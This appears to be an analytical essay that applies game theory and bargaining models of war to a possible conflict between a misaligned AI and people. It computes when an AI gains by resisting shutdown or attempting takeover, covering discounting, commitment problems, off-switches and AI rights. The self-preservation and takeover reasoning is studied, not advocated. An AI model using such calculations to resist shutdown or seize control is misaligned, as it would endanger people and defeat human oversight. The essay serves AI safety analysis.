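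All four models played the character well when the description was in their prompt. Training the character into them was harder. On the main test, the two Gemma models ended up about as cautious as their prompted versions, while the two Qwen models improved much less. But the best Qwen models did well when Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger task or having the model act through a software tool. They chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the earlier study's examples. When the questions didn't list options, the models trained on examples often filled in their usual template and put the whole budget on the gamble. They had apparently learned how to answer a type of question, which is of little use in an agent that may one day face a real opportunity without a list of options.

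Even the better results concern hypothetical lotteries. In the $70,000 question, "cooperating" only means picking the first option, and nobody pays the model or asks it to give up a rebellion. The largest model had 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The training also had side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down favourable gambles on every question near the point of indifference. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which could make deferred payment less attractive. If a system discounted the future at 50% a year instead of 10%, the $633 for five-year-old alignment work would become nearly $3,000.

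## The costs of conflict and the alternative of a settlement

A paperclip maker that values the last star as much as the first won't give up on takeover for a tiny payment, but it may still accept a better deal. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, and a settlement would let them share it instead.

War reduces the agent's paperclip output in three ways. It uses up resources, because steel that goes into missiles never becomes paperclips, whoever wins. It damages what the sides are fighting over, as in Carlsmith's example of a kingdom reduced to a nuclear wasteland. The winner also loses production while it rebuilds, because a captured factory makes nothing until somebody repairs the power station.

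Suppose the world's factories could make one unit of paperclips a year for a century, so the intact world is worth 100 units. The agent spends 5 units' worth of steel on weapons. Bombing puts a tenth of the mines out of use for the century, leaving enough ore for 0.9 units a year, and the agent spends the first ten years repairing power stations. If it wins, it makes 81 units in the remaining 90 years, or 76 after subtracting the weapons. If it loses, it has lost 5 units. If peace is worth 40 units, war is better on average only if the agent's chance of winning is above 45/81, or about 56%. The threshold would be 40% for a war that used no resources and did no damage.

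A patient agent loses almost nothing from a ten-year delay, and wrecking its factories only delays it further, because it can build new ones. Only the loss of something irreplaceable does it lasting damage. A paperclip maker would find few such things on Earth, since bombing a mine buries the iron without destroying it. Carlsmith's kingdom would be a much stronger deterrent to an agent that wanted cathedrals.

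### The range of possible settlements

War uses up resources that could have gone into production, and it is risky for any side that isn't certain to win. Barnett therefore argues that fighting is a poor way to get rich, even against weak opponents. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats the fact that wars happen anyway as the central puzzle about war. If both sides lose something by fighting, both would do better to agree beforehand on the division that the war would have led to.

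Let the prize be worth 1, let p be the AI's probability of winning it, and let fighting cost the AI a and people b. War is then worth p − a to the AI and 1 − p − b to people. A settlement that gives the AI a share x leaves people with 1 − x. The AI prefers the settlement to war if x > p − a, and people prefer it if 1 − x > 1 − p − b, which is the same as x < p + b. Both sides therefore prefer every division in which

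p − a < x < p + b

This set of divisions is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war, so there is room for a deal whenever fighting costs anything.

If the AI has a 90% chance of winning and war costs each side 0.05, fighting is worth 0.85 to the AI and 0.05 to people. The AI will accept any share above 0.85, and people are better off conceding any share below 0.95 than fighting. If they agree on 0.9, each side gets 0.05 more than it would expect from a war.

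Fearon's model gives people a selfish reason to raise B, the value of the AI's best peaceful alternative. If an AI expects 0.85 from war and only 0.3 from the present arrangement, it has a good reason to threaten war, and people who believe the threat have an equally good reason to offer it 0.9. Fearon therefore rejects the common explanation that a war happens when one side expects to gain more than it loses. This explains why a side would prefer war to the present arrangement, but not why the two sides fail to find a better one.

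Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a version of the model in which war destroys a fixed proportion of the prize. If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the prize, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so both gain from any deal that gives each of them more than that. If the AI instead has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 0.72 and people expect 0.08. The AI then bears 0.18 of the 0.2 that war destroys, because it would probably own whatever is left. Damage to the prize therefore gives a strong AI more reason to settle than it gives a weak one.

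### How little people might keep

A settlement can be better than war for both sides and still be terrible for people. In the first example, people keep between 5% and 15% of the prize. If they hold all of it today, they lose 85% of it even under the most favourable deal.

People's share can be at most 1 − p + a, the AI's chance of losing plus its cost of fighting. Both may shrink as the AI gets stronger.

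| AI's odds of winning | Cost of war to the AI | Smallest share the AI accepts | Most that people can keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 55% |
| 90% | 5% | 85% | 15% |
| 99% | 5% | 94% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.01% |

People may not even get the most the AI would concede. Where the two sides settle within the range depends on how well they bargain, and risk aversion weakens people's position. If people value a share y of the prize at √y, and war still lowers expected utility by 0.05, they will concede up to 99.75% in the second row to avoid it. An AI with the same utility function would accept as little as 72%. Risk aversion therefore widens the range in both directions, which makes a settlement more likely but doesn't make its terms better for people.

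Even 0.01% might be plenty for people if the total grows enough. If AI systems make the economy ten thousand times larger, 0.01% of it will be as large as today's entire economy. But people need land and food in the meantime, and the Earth doesn't grow. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would take up about 4% of the world's land, and farming currently uses about a third of it. An area equal to 0.01% of the land is smaller than Kuwait. For people to live decently on a tiny share of everything, that share would have to include most of the habitable Earth, with the AI getting the rest of space.

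The AI might find that division inconvenient, because it would want the Earth most at the beginning. Its first factories and power stations would be here, and it couldn't put solar panels on the fields that people keep for wheat.

People could try to get better settlement terms by making war more damaging to the AI. For example, they could build a dead man's switch that would wreck power stations and chip factories if people stopped resetting it. If the AI was certain to win a war, but the switch raised its losses from 5% to 30% of the prize, people could keep up to 30% in a settlement. But the AI would have to believe that people had really set up the switch and that it couldn't disable it, and an AI spread over many sites might lose too little, even in a nuclear war, for the threat to work. A faulty switch could also destroy everything during peace.

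The model also treats people as a single party with a single share. A deal that left 5% of the prize to a few thousand rich people and nothing to anyone else would fall within the range as long as those few decided whether to fight.

### War damage and the resources of space

The costs assumed in these examples may be much too high if the AI wants to use the resources of space. A natural reply to Barnett is that the costs of a war on Earth would matter little to such an AI. Even if it spent fifty years rebuilding, the loss might be negligible compared with the energy of billions of stars.

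An AI set back by fifty years would lose about one part in 110 million of everything it could ever reach. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, a spacecraft that left today at nearly the speed of light could never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay reduces that distance by about one light year. The volume within reach is proportional to the cube of the distance, so it shrinks each year by about three parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion.

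So the reply is right about waste. An AI that was certain to win and valued resources equally at every date would give up at most one part in 110 million to avoid such a war.

It does not refute the other half of Barnett's argument, which concerns risk. If the AI has a 1% chance of losing the war and being shut down, it loses 1% of everything it could expect to gain, about a million times as much as it would lose from the fifty-year delay. It should therefore be willing to give up a great deal to avoid fighting, and people would want very little by comparison. If leaving them the whole solar system delayed its expansion by fifty years, the AI would lose only one part in 110 million, since one star among so many hardly counts. Even if a war caused no delay, the AI should prefer this deal unless its chance of losing were below one in 110 million.

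People could still build a rival AI later. For the first AI, a 1% chance of losing half of the reachable universe to a rival is an expected loss of 0.5% of the reachable universe, which is far more than it would lose from war damage or from giving up the solar system. For a patient AI that wants to expand into space, the decision depends mostly on whether it sees more risk in fighting a war it might lose or in trusting people not to start one later.

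### Disagreement about who would win

If there is always some deal that both sides prefer to war, then war between rational sides needs an explanation. The two main explanations Fearon accepts are that the sides have private information they have reason to misrepresent, and that they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

If the two sides have private information, they may estimate the AI's chance of winning differently. The AI demands more than its own estimate minus a, and people concede less than their estimate plus b, so no deal is possible if the AI's estimate exceeds theirs by more than a + b. If a and b are both 0.05, a difference of more than ten percentage points rules out a deal. For example, if the AI believes it has a 90% chance of winning and people put its chance at 70%, it will demand more than 0.85 and they will offer less than 0.75. When both sides would lose little by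 fighting, even a small disagreement can rule out a deal, which is one more reason to worry about an AI that could fight without losing much.

Goldstein thinks people and AI systems are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. We can score an AI system on exams, but nobody knows how to convert that score into a chance of winning a war. Such a war might be fought over computer networks rather than territory, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Even the AI's makers can't work out its plans by examining its internal workings.

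He admits that this isn't enough, because two sides can both find a question hard and still give the same answer. But an AI might analyse the same evidence very differently. People may also be overconfident. Someone who thinks of AI systems as docile tools will assume people are certain to win and, if the cost of conflict is 0.05, will concede a share of at most 0.05, however strong the AI really is.

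The AI could try to correct the mistake by telling people how strong it is, but a weak AI would make the same claim to get a better deal. Proving its strength may also weaken it. For example, if the AI demonstrates that it can shut down the power grid through a software flaw, people will fix the flaw, and the AI's odds of winning a conflict will fall.

People may then be right to risk a war. Say they think the AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, and that war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.05. A strong AI will accept anything above 0.85, and a weak one anything above 0.35. If people offer just over 0.85, the AI will accept whether it is strong or weak, and they will keep almost 0.15. If they offer just over 0.35, a weak AI will accept and leave them almost 0.65, but a strong one will attack, and they can expect only 0.05 from the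 war. The lower offer therefore gives them about 0.35 on average, more than twice as much as the higher one, even though it carries a 50% chance of war.

On these numbers, people who want the largest expected share should make the safe offer only if they are more than 83% sure that the AI is strong. *The Causes of War*, an outline of a university lecture, lists this problem as the risk-return trade-off. People who think defeat would end everything they value would be more cautious. But the AI can't be sure how cautious they are, and it has a reason to exaggerate its strength to frighten them.

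### Deals that a shift in power would break

Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one of them would later gain by breaking it. He argues that this is why a declining power may attack a rising one. The declining power attacks because it can't rely on the rising power to make concessions later. If it could, concessions now and later could prevent the attack despite the rising power's growth.

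Goldstein describes a conflict with two rounds, in which whoever wins a war in the first round also gets the second round's prize. Suppose each round has a prize of 1 and a war costs each side 0.05. The AI has a 30% chance of winning a war now and will have a 90% chance in the second round. If people attack now, they can expect 70% of two prizes minus the cost of war, or 1.35. If they don't, the AI could let them keep the whole first prize, but in the second round it won't accept less than the 0.85 it could expect from war. People would get at most 1.15 in total, so they should attack.

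The AI expects only 0.55 from a war now, so both sides would be better off than in a war if it took nothing in the first round and 0.6 in the second. But in the second round the AI can demand at least 0.85 by threatening war. People know this from the start, which gives them a reason to attack before then. An AI that foresees this attack may decide to strike first, and Saklakov models that fear as a separate game.

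Whether the two sides can reach a settlement depends on the size of the shift. If the AI's odds were going to rise from 30% to less than 70%, it could give people enough in the first round to make up for what they would lose in the second. Goldstein cites a later result of Fearon's that rational sides can reliably bargain through a gradual shift in power. Sudden shifts are more dangerous, and Goldstein expects AI to produce them because AI systems get better as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain an ability abruptly, and may help to design more capable successors. His historical examples include Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

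The comparison with countries leaves out that people build AI systems themselves and can decide to make them stronger more slowly, whereas Israel could stop Iraq's programme only by force or diplomacy. Goldstein therefore proposes limits on the growth of AI capabilities and on AI systems' ability to improve other AI systems. These limits would make a preventive war less attractive to both sides, but competing companies and countries would have trouble agreeing on them.

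Some deals would shift the balance of power, and Goldstein's clearest example is an off-switch. If accepting one would cut the AI's odds of winning from 50% to 10%, the AI would want a lot in return. Once the switch was in place, however, people could take most of that back, because the AI would then accept any share above 0.05. Compensating the AI in instalments doesn't solve this, since people could stop after the first one. A right to self-improvement creates the same problem in reverse, because people would be giving the AI the means to demand more later.

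A third possible explanation for war is that some prizes seem impossible to divide. For example, only one party can have the final say over whether the AI stays switched on. Fearon finds this explanation weaker than the other two, because the sides can compensate each other on other issues, take turns or draw lots. A draw that gave the AI a 90% chance of the prize would be worth 0.9 to it and 0.1 to people. War with the same odds would be worth 0.05 less to each. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize. Robert Powell (2006), a different Powell from the one who counted coups, concludes that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem.

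Goldstein also worries that people and AI systems would find it hard to limit a war. Countries at war often observe limits, called focal points, that both sides recognise without having to agree on them, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no civilians or cities, and its data centres may be inside our cities, so people couldn't threaten to answer an attack on a city in kind.

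He illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side does best by matching the other, and it should choose limited war only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. Without a recognisable limit, both sides may lack that confidence.

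This is a good reason to expect a war with AI to be more destructive, but it doesn't obviously make war more likely. If both sides foresee that any war will become total, their expected costs rise and the bargaining range widens. The danger is greater when one side starts a war that it wrongly expects to keep small.

Goldstein's argument applies to AI systems of roughly human-level power. He sets aside dramatically stronger systems, which he compares to people who step on anthills without bargaining with the ants. For roughly human-level systems, he argues that disagreements and broken promises would be common enough to make war a significant risk even if both sides were rational. The losses from war are therefore not enough on their own to predict peace with confidence. But this doesn't show that attacking is usually an AI's best option, since better measurement and slower growth reduce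 both problems.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law could solve part of the commitment problem by letting AI systems trade. They start from current law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it. An AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is much less valuable to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the company will want to switch off or retrain the first AI. The AI will want to resist, and if it does, governments may try even harder to shut it down.

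A draft that Salib and Goldstein circulated in 2024 represents this as a game in which people and a moderately powerful AI each decide whether to attack. The payoffs, with people's first, are:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and people face the same choice. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

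Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help much, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be shut down arbitrarily would usually fail too, though it looks more promising. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and it makes the AI better off only by making people worse off. In the game above, each side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent unless it got at least 5,000 from peace. Peace is worth only 6,000 in total, so no way of dividing it would give both sides enough.

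Trade can give people and AI systems a reason to avoid conflict, because it increases their total wealth. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. A contract in which people and AI systems promise never to destroy each other would be worthless, because the destroyed side could not sue. But a court can enforce a contract in which people give an AI computing time in return for a cure for a cancer. Each exchange makes both sides a little richer, and a side that destroys the other loses the gains from all future trade.

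The original payoffs give an idea of how much trade this would take. Let T be the value to each side of all its future trade, which it gets only if neither side attacks. Peace is then worth 3,000 + T to each. If T is more than 2,000, attacking a peaceful opponent no longer pays. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side also needs some confidence in the other. If r is the probability that the other side will be peaceful, leaving it alone is the better choice when

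r(3,000 + T) > 5,000r + 1,000(1 − r)

which simplifies to r > 1,000/(T − 1,000). With T at 3,000, each side must be more than 50% sure that the other won't attack. With T at 11,000, it need only be more than 10% sure. Trade on a large enough scale could therefore keep the peace between sides that hardly trust each other.

But both sides must gain enough from trade. If trade is worth 11,000 to people but only 1,000 to the AI, the AI still gets more by attacking (5,000) than by not attacking (4,000), and people who realise this will attack as well. For peace to hold, the AI has to expect more from its future dealings with people than it would get by taking their property now, however rich it makes them.

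Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade may be why economically interdependent countries are less likely to fight. This is encouraging but far from decisive, since Germany and Britain were important trading partners in 1914 and still went to war. Neither government had reason to think its country could soon do without the other, whereas an AI might one day do everything that people do, at a lower cost. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could still have a comparative advantage, meaning that the AI could gain by leaving some tasks to them even if it were better at all of them.

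Trade can't keep the peace on its own if both sides know when it will stop being worthwhile, because the peace may break down long before then. Suppose trade is worth 11,000 to the AI today, but everyone expects its value to fall below 2,000 in twenty years. The AI will then have a reason to attack in twenty years, so people have a reason to attack first, while they can still win, and the AI can foresee this too.

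Rights may also make an AI more dangerous. An AI that can own property can save its earnings and buy more computers, which raises its chance of winning a later war. People might respond by taxing or confiscating its wealth. If AI systems owned 95% of all capital and had no vote, they would have good reason to expect this and to get weapons before it happened. Rights would thus improve both the AI's peaceful alternative and its odds of winning a war, and which effect is larger may change over time. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways. They see the rights as a foundation for imposing legal duties on AI systems, because systems that own property have something to lose.

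*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger rights, under which an AI would legally own its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computing power it needs to exist. People could not take these away, just as they cannot take away a person's right to bodily integrity. This would seem to make an off-switch illegal. Some experts fear that giving AI systems any rights at all would have the same result.

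*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers this fear by pointing out that human rights often conflict and that courts have long experience of balancing them. For example, courts imprison people who have a right to liberty, but only after a trial. A similar procedure for AI systems would make shutdown selective, and Capozza's account of coups suggests that this would give them a reason to behave.

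But a trial takes time, and an AI that knew it was facing one could attack before the verdict. People could reduce this danger by switching the AI off before the hearing, much as police can arrest a suspect before a trial. The AI would lose little by waiting if it could rely on the court to switch it back on. If it couldn't, it would have much the same reason to resist as an AI with no rights.

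## Discounting and time horizons

How much it matters to an AI if a court switches it off for a month and then back on depends on how the AI values time. It matters very little to the paperclip maker, which counts all the paperclips ever made and values one made in a million years as much as one made this afternoon. The same patience makes distant galaxies worth a war to it. An agent that cared less about late paperclips would have much less to gain from winning.

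Agents can care less about the future in different ways. A robot that must bring coffee within five minutes has a deadline. Coffee after six minutes is worth nothing to it, and coffee after two minutes is no better than coffee after four. A paperclip maker that counts only the paperclips made before 2040, and values them all equally, has a finite horizon. An agent that discounts steadily counts the paperclips made in every year, but values each year's paperclips a fixed percentage less than those of the year before.

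A deadline rules out only the kinds of power that take too long to get. The coffee robot has no time to seize the world, but it can still knock away a hand reaching for its off-switch, and it has a reason to, because it can't deliver the coffee once it's switched off.

### Time to take power and time to use it

Carlsmith argues that for an agent to seek power, it has to care about results far enough ahead to both get the power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might do better with a lot of extra computing power, but it may not have time to hack into anything to get it. The horizon an agent needs depends on how fast it works. If an AI could take over the world in a weekend, a horizon of a month might be enough.

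The two halves of the condition show up in a simple calculation. Let a takeover last D years, during which the agent makes nothing. If it wins, it makes s units of paperclips a year from then on, and if it loses, it makes none. Peace brings b units a year. An agent that counts only the next H years should attempt takeover if

q > bH / (s(H − D))

and one that never stops counting but discounts at a yearly rate i should attempt it if

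q > (b/s)(1 + i)^D

The table uses a takeover that lasts five years, with 100 units a year after victory and 40 in peace.

| How the agent values time | Break-even odds |
| --- | --- |
| Counts the next 5 years | none high enough |
| Counts the next 8 years | none high enough |
| Counts the next 10 years | 80% |
| Counts the next 20 years | 53% |
| Counts the next 100 years | 42% |
| Discounts at 1% a year | 42% |
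| Discounts at 10% a year | 64% |
| Discounts at 20% a year | just under 100% |

An agent with a five-year horizon can win the war but has no time left to benefit from it. With an eight-year horizon, it gets three years of full production after the war, for a total of 300 units, but it would get 320 by staying at peace.

An agent's incentive to attack depends partly on whether its horizon is a fixed date or moves forward with time. An agent that counts only paperclips made before 2040 becomes safer as 2040 approaches, since a five-year war started in 2036 would end too late to help. It also can't wait long for better odds, so if it attacks, it will probably do so early. An agent that always looks ten years ahead doesn't become safer in this way, because in 2040 it will still be planning for the next ten years.

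Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for building AI systems that care about the unlimited future. Many tasks people want done are too short for large-scale power to help. He names two exceptions: helping a company grow over the next five years and managing someone's retirement savings. Five years is too short for the takeover in the table, but an AI that needed only one year to win would break even at 50%. Long horizons might also arise by accident. Carlsmith's example is an AI that is trained to be harmless and takes this to include minimising harm in the distant future.

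### A distant prize and a near one

At a discount rate of 10% a year, a benefit 100 years away keeps about 0.007% of its value, and one 1,000 years away keeps about 4 parts in 10^42.

Reaching more resources over time can't make up for this discounting. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space an agent can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between year 100 and year 1,000, that volume grows at most a thousandfold, while the discounted value of each star on arrival falls by a factor of about 10^37.

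We can even put a number on the whole prize. The Sun's neighbourhood contains about four stars per thousand cubic light years. Let the agent's probes set out today in every direction at the speed of light, and let each star count once, on the day a probe arrives. If stars were equally dense everywhere, all the stars the agent could ever reach would together be worth

0.004 × 4π × 2/δ³

stars today, where δ is the natural logarithm of 1.1, or about 0.095. That comes to roughly 120 stars. An agent that would get one star from peace would have attacked for ten trillion undiscounted stars at odds of one in ten trillion. For a prize worth 120, it needs odds of nearly 1%.

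The result is sensitive to the discount rate, because δ is cubed in the formula. At 1% a year, the same stars are worth about 100,000 today. So we need to know how much an agent discounts the future, not just that it does so a little.

Discounting at the higher rate, 10%, makes the value of distant galaxies negligible but leaves most of the value of controlling the Earth. If it takes three years to conquer the Earth and get the factories running, 75% of the prize's value remains. The break-even probability of a successful takeover then rises from 40% to 53% if the peaceful alternative is worth 40% of the undiscounted prize, and from 5% to about 7% if it is worth 5%.

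Discounting can also make an attack more attractive, if force would bring results sooner than peace. Suppose people promise an AI 40 units in ten years, and it could seize 100 units within one year. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise is worth about 15 units today and the seized units about 91. If a failed attack would leave the AI with nothing, the chance of success it needs to break even falls from 40% without discounting to 17%. A distant reward is therefore a poor way for developers to keep an impatient AI loyal.

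### Saklakov's model

In Saklakov's model of confrontation, an AI receives reward r per time step and has discount factor g, and people shut it down with probability p at each step. Confronting people reduces the AI's reward once, by C, and permanently ends the risk of shutdown.

If the AI cooperates forever, its second reward is worth g(1 − p)r, its third is worth that factor squared times r, and so on. The series adds up to

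V(cooperate) = r / (1 − g(1 − p))

If it confronts people at once, it pays C, earns nothing during that step, and then collects its reward undisturbed:

V(confront) = −C + gr / (1 − g)

In the first formula, impatience and the risk of shutdown both make later rewards count for less. A takeover removes only the risk, so a very impatient AI has little to gain from it.

Subtracting one value from the other and setting r to 1 gives the highest cost at which confrontation still pays:

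C* = g / (1 − g) − 1 / (1 − g(1 − p))

With g = 0.99 and p = 0.01, C* is 99 − 50.25, or 48.75 steps of reward. With g = 0.9 and p = 0.1, it is only 3.74. The second AI runs ten times the risk at each step, but it values its whole future at no more than ten steps of reward, so it won't give up much to protect that future. With g and p both at 0.5, C* is negative. That AI shouldn't fight even if all it would lose by fighting is one step's reward.

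Saklakov calculates how patient an AI must be to have a reason to fight when C is zero. Its discount factor g must exceed (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/(1 + √p), where p is the risk of shutdown per step. At a 1% risk per step, g must be above 0.91. An AI with g = 0.99 has no reason to fight, even when C is zero, if people can keep the risk of shutdown below about one in 10,000 per step.

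These thresholds sit badly with Saklakov's general claim. He argues that for almost all reward functions a misaligned AI has a positive incentive to take control, and that it wants to avoid shutdown "at virtually any cost". Yet his own formula sets a limit on the cost. Of the six cases he lists, confrontation leaves the AI worse off in four. (He calls one of the four roughly indifferent, though the AI would lose a third of a step's reward.)

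The general claim rests on the power-seeking theorem of Turner and colleagues, which is about how many reward functions make an agent prefer staying on to being off. An agent can have that preference without being willing to give up 50 steps' reward to stay on. The model supports a narrower claim, that an extremely patient AI under a permanent threat of shutdown should give up almost anything to remove that threat, provided that the attempt is sure to work. If p stays fixed and g approaches 1, the value of confrontation grows without limit, while cooperation can never be worth more than r/p, which is 100 steps' reward at a 1% risk.

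### Trust or preempt

Saklakov then lets people respond. They can trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. If people trust the AI and it cooperates, both sides do well. If they trust it and it fights, they suffer a catastrophe. If they shut down an AI that would have cooperated, they lose its services and it gets nothing. If they try to shut it down and it fights, both sides do badly.

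He concludes that there can be no stable peace if the AI gains, or merely loses nothing, by fighting people who trust it, because people who know this will strike first. If the AI would lose by fighting, trust and cooperation can last, because neither side gains by abandoning them on its own.

Even then, peace isn't guaranteed. Saklakov compares the situation to a security dilemma, in which mutual attack is also an equilibrium, so each side needs some confidence in the other. He describes people's payoffs only in words, but we can use illustrative numbers to estimate how much confidence they might need. Suppose people value peace at 10, shutting down a harmless AI at 5, a fight that they start at 2, and a surprise takeover at -100. They should then trust the AI only if they think the probability that it will fight is below about 5%.

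Saklakov notes that the AI's incentive also depends on what it expects from people, though he holds this expectation fixed in the game. An AI with g = 0.99 that would lose 60 steps' reward by fighting stays peaceful at a 1% risk of shutdown, because its loss is above the threshold of 48.75. If it learns that nervous operators have raised the risk to 10%, the threshold rises to about 90 and it should fight, so the operators' fear would have caused the attack. Cutting the risk to 0.1% would lower the threshold to 8, and many more AI systems would then lose more than they gained by fighting. The game doesn't let people cut the risk or offer any kind of payment or deal.

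### When the attempt can fail

In Saklakov's model, every attempt succeeds, so waiting cannot improve the AI's odds, and it should either fight immediately or not at all. He admits that the analysis would be harder if delay could improve its chances.

The extension that follows is not his. Give the attempt a probability q of success, let failure be worth nothing, and let control multiply the AI's reward per step by k. With no further cost, the attempt is worth qkg/(1 − g) steps of reward, and the break-even odds are

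q = (1 − g) / (kg(1 − g(1 − p)))

| Risk of shutdown per step | Break-even odds, same reward after takeover | Break-even odds, hundredfold reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.09% |

All the rows have g = 0.99. An AI that only wants to continue its present job has a real but limited reason to attack, and the chance of success it needs to justify attacking depends heavily on the risk of shutdown.

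The last column is much more alarming. It describes a paperclip maker that runs one factory in peace and would run a hundred after a takeover. The risk of shutdown is secondary for that agent. Even if that risk is 0.1%, it should attack when it has a one in a hundred chance of success. A larger peacetime business would restrain it. If lawful growth gave it ten factories instead of one, its break-even odds would be ten times as high in every row.

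### What patience does

In Saklakov's model, impatient agents are safe and patient ones dangerous, but only because the risk of shutdown never ends. An AI that faces a 1% risk of shutdown at every step, forever, is certain to be shut down eventually, so the more it cares about the distant future, the less it can gain from cooperating.

In the second case, the risk lasts only 100 steps, after which people trust the AI enough to leave it running. The next table compares the two cases for an AI whose reward stays the same after a takeover.

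| Discount factor | Break-even odds, 1% risk for ever | Break-even odds, 1% risk for 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | none high enough | none high enough |
| 0.99 | 51% | 57% |
| 0.999 | 9% | 39% |
| 0.9999 | 1% | 37% |

With a 1% risk at each step, the AI has a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. A very patient AI barely discounts over 100 steps, so it compares that 37% with its chance of winning a fight. The end of probation makes little difference to the AI with g = 0.99, which cares mostly about the next hundred steps. For the most patient AI, it raises the break-even chance of winning from 1% to 37%. A believable promise of eventual safety therefore matters most to the agents that would otherwise be the most dangerous.

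Patience also makes lasting cooperation more valuable. In the game by Salib and Goldstein, attacking a peaceful partner stops paying once future trade is worth more than 2,000 to the attacker. If trade brings 100 a year, starting next year, it is worth 1,000 to an agent that discounts at 10% and 10,000 to one that discounts at 1%. The impatient agent attacks and the patient one keeps trading. (A patient agent can also wait for better odds at little cost, so its good behaviour may not last.)

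This example treats what the attacker seizes as a lump sum. In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argue that a long future can favour war if victory instead brings a lasting advantage. War is costly in the short run, and both sides have reasons to settle. But when doing better than your opponent today means doing better tomorrow as well, the rewards of winning compound, and a side that settles gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. War can therefore occur even when both sides are rational and neither is mistaken about the other's strength. Skaperdas (2006) contrasts war, which can reward the winner far into the future, with an armed peace that tends to preserve the status quo.

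In a simple example, two equally strong sides share a prize worth 1 each year. In an armed peace, each side gets half and spends 0.1 a year on weapons, leaving 0.4. In a war, neither side gets anything for the first year, and then the winner takes the whole prize every year and no longer needs weapons. Each side has an even chance of winning, so it expects 0.5 a year from the second year on. With a yearly discount factor g, peace is worth 0.4/(1 − g) and war is worth 0.5g/(1 − g), so war is better when g is above 0.8.

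The two sides keep the peace if they care mainly about this year, but fight if they also care about the distant future. Both would do even better if they disarmed and each took 0.5 a year from the start, but they face a commitment problem because each could gain by secretly keeping its weapons. An AI and the people overseeing it could be in a similar position. Monitoring, testing and evasion use up resources on both sides every year, and a victory would put an end to this.

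A very patient agent gives little weight to one-off gains and losses, such as the loot from a raid or the damage from a war. It compares what it would get each year in a lasting peace with what it would get each year after a victory, weighted by the probability of winning. We can't tell which is larger just from knowing that the agent is patient.

### Time preferences of language models

Today's language models are not paperclip makers, but researchers can ask them to choose between money now and more money later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or various sums between one month and five years later. It then fitted two curves to the answers. One was exponential, which is steady discounting. The other was hyperbolic, which means that a sum x after a delay d is worth

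x / (1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply the value falls. GPT-4o's answers closely followed the hyperbola, and the hyperbola fitted better as models got larger.

The difference is small over a few years but huge over long periods. With k at 0.1 per year, a benefit 100 years away keeps 9% of its value and one 1,000 years away keeps 1%, whereas steady discounting leaves almost nothing. If ten trillion stars took 50 million years to reach, they would still be worth about two million stars today. Distant galaxies would therefore matter again to an agent that really discounted in this way. However, nobody has tested a model over such periods, and a curve fitted to answers about delays of up to five years is a poor guide to them.

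*Utility Engineering* takes the hyperbolic shape to mean that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But the shape alone doesn't show that, because a hyperbola with a large discount parameter k falls very steeply at first. People also discount hyperbolically, and they are often very impatient.

Estimates of language models' discount rate, k, differ between studies. *LLM economicus?* (2024) tested delays from one month to 50 years and found that every model discounted more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. It estimated k at 0.0016 per day for a Claude and a Gemini model, against 0.013 for people. At those rates, a payment a year away keeps 63% of its value for the models and 17% for people. The two studies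 used different models and questions, so they don't show that models' discount rates have fallen.

The patience also proved inconsistent when Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested two small Qwen models further. They varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find when each model would switch between taking the money now and waiting. When told to reason first, the smaller model chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and mentioned inflation. The larger model, playing a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for the same sum it could have had immediately. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show the expected pattern of waiting more often for a higher premium and less often when the delay was longer.

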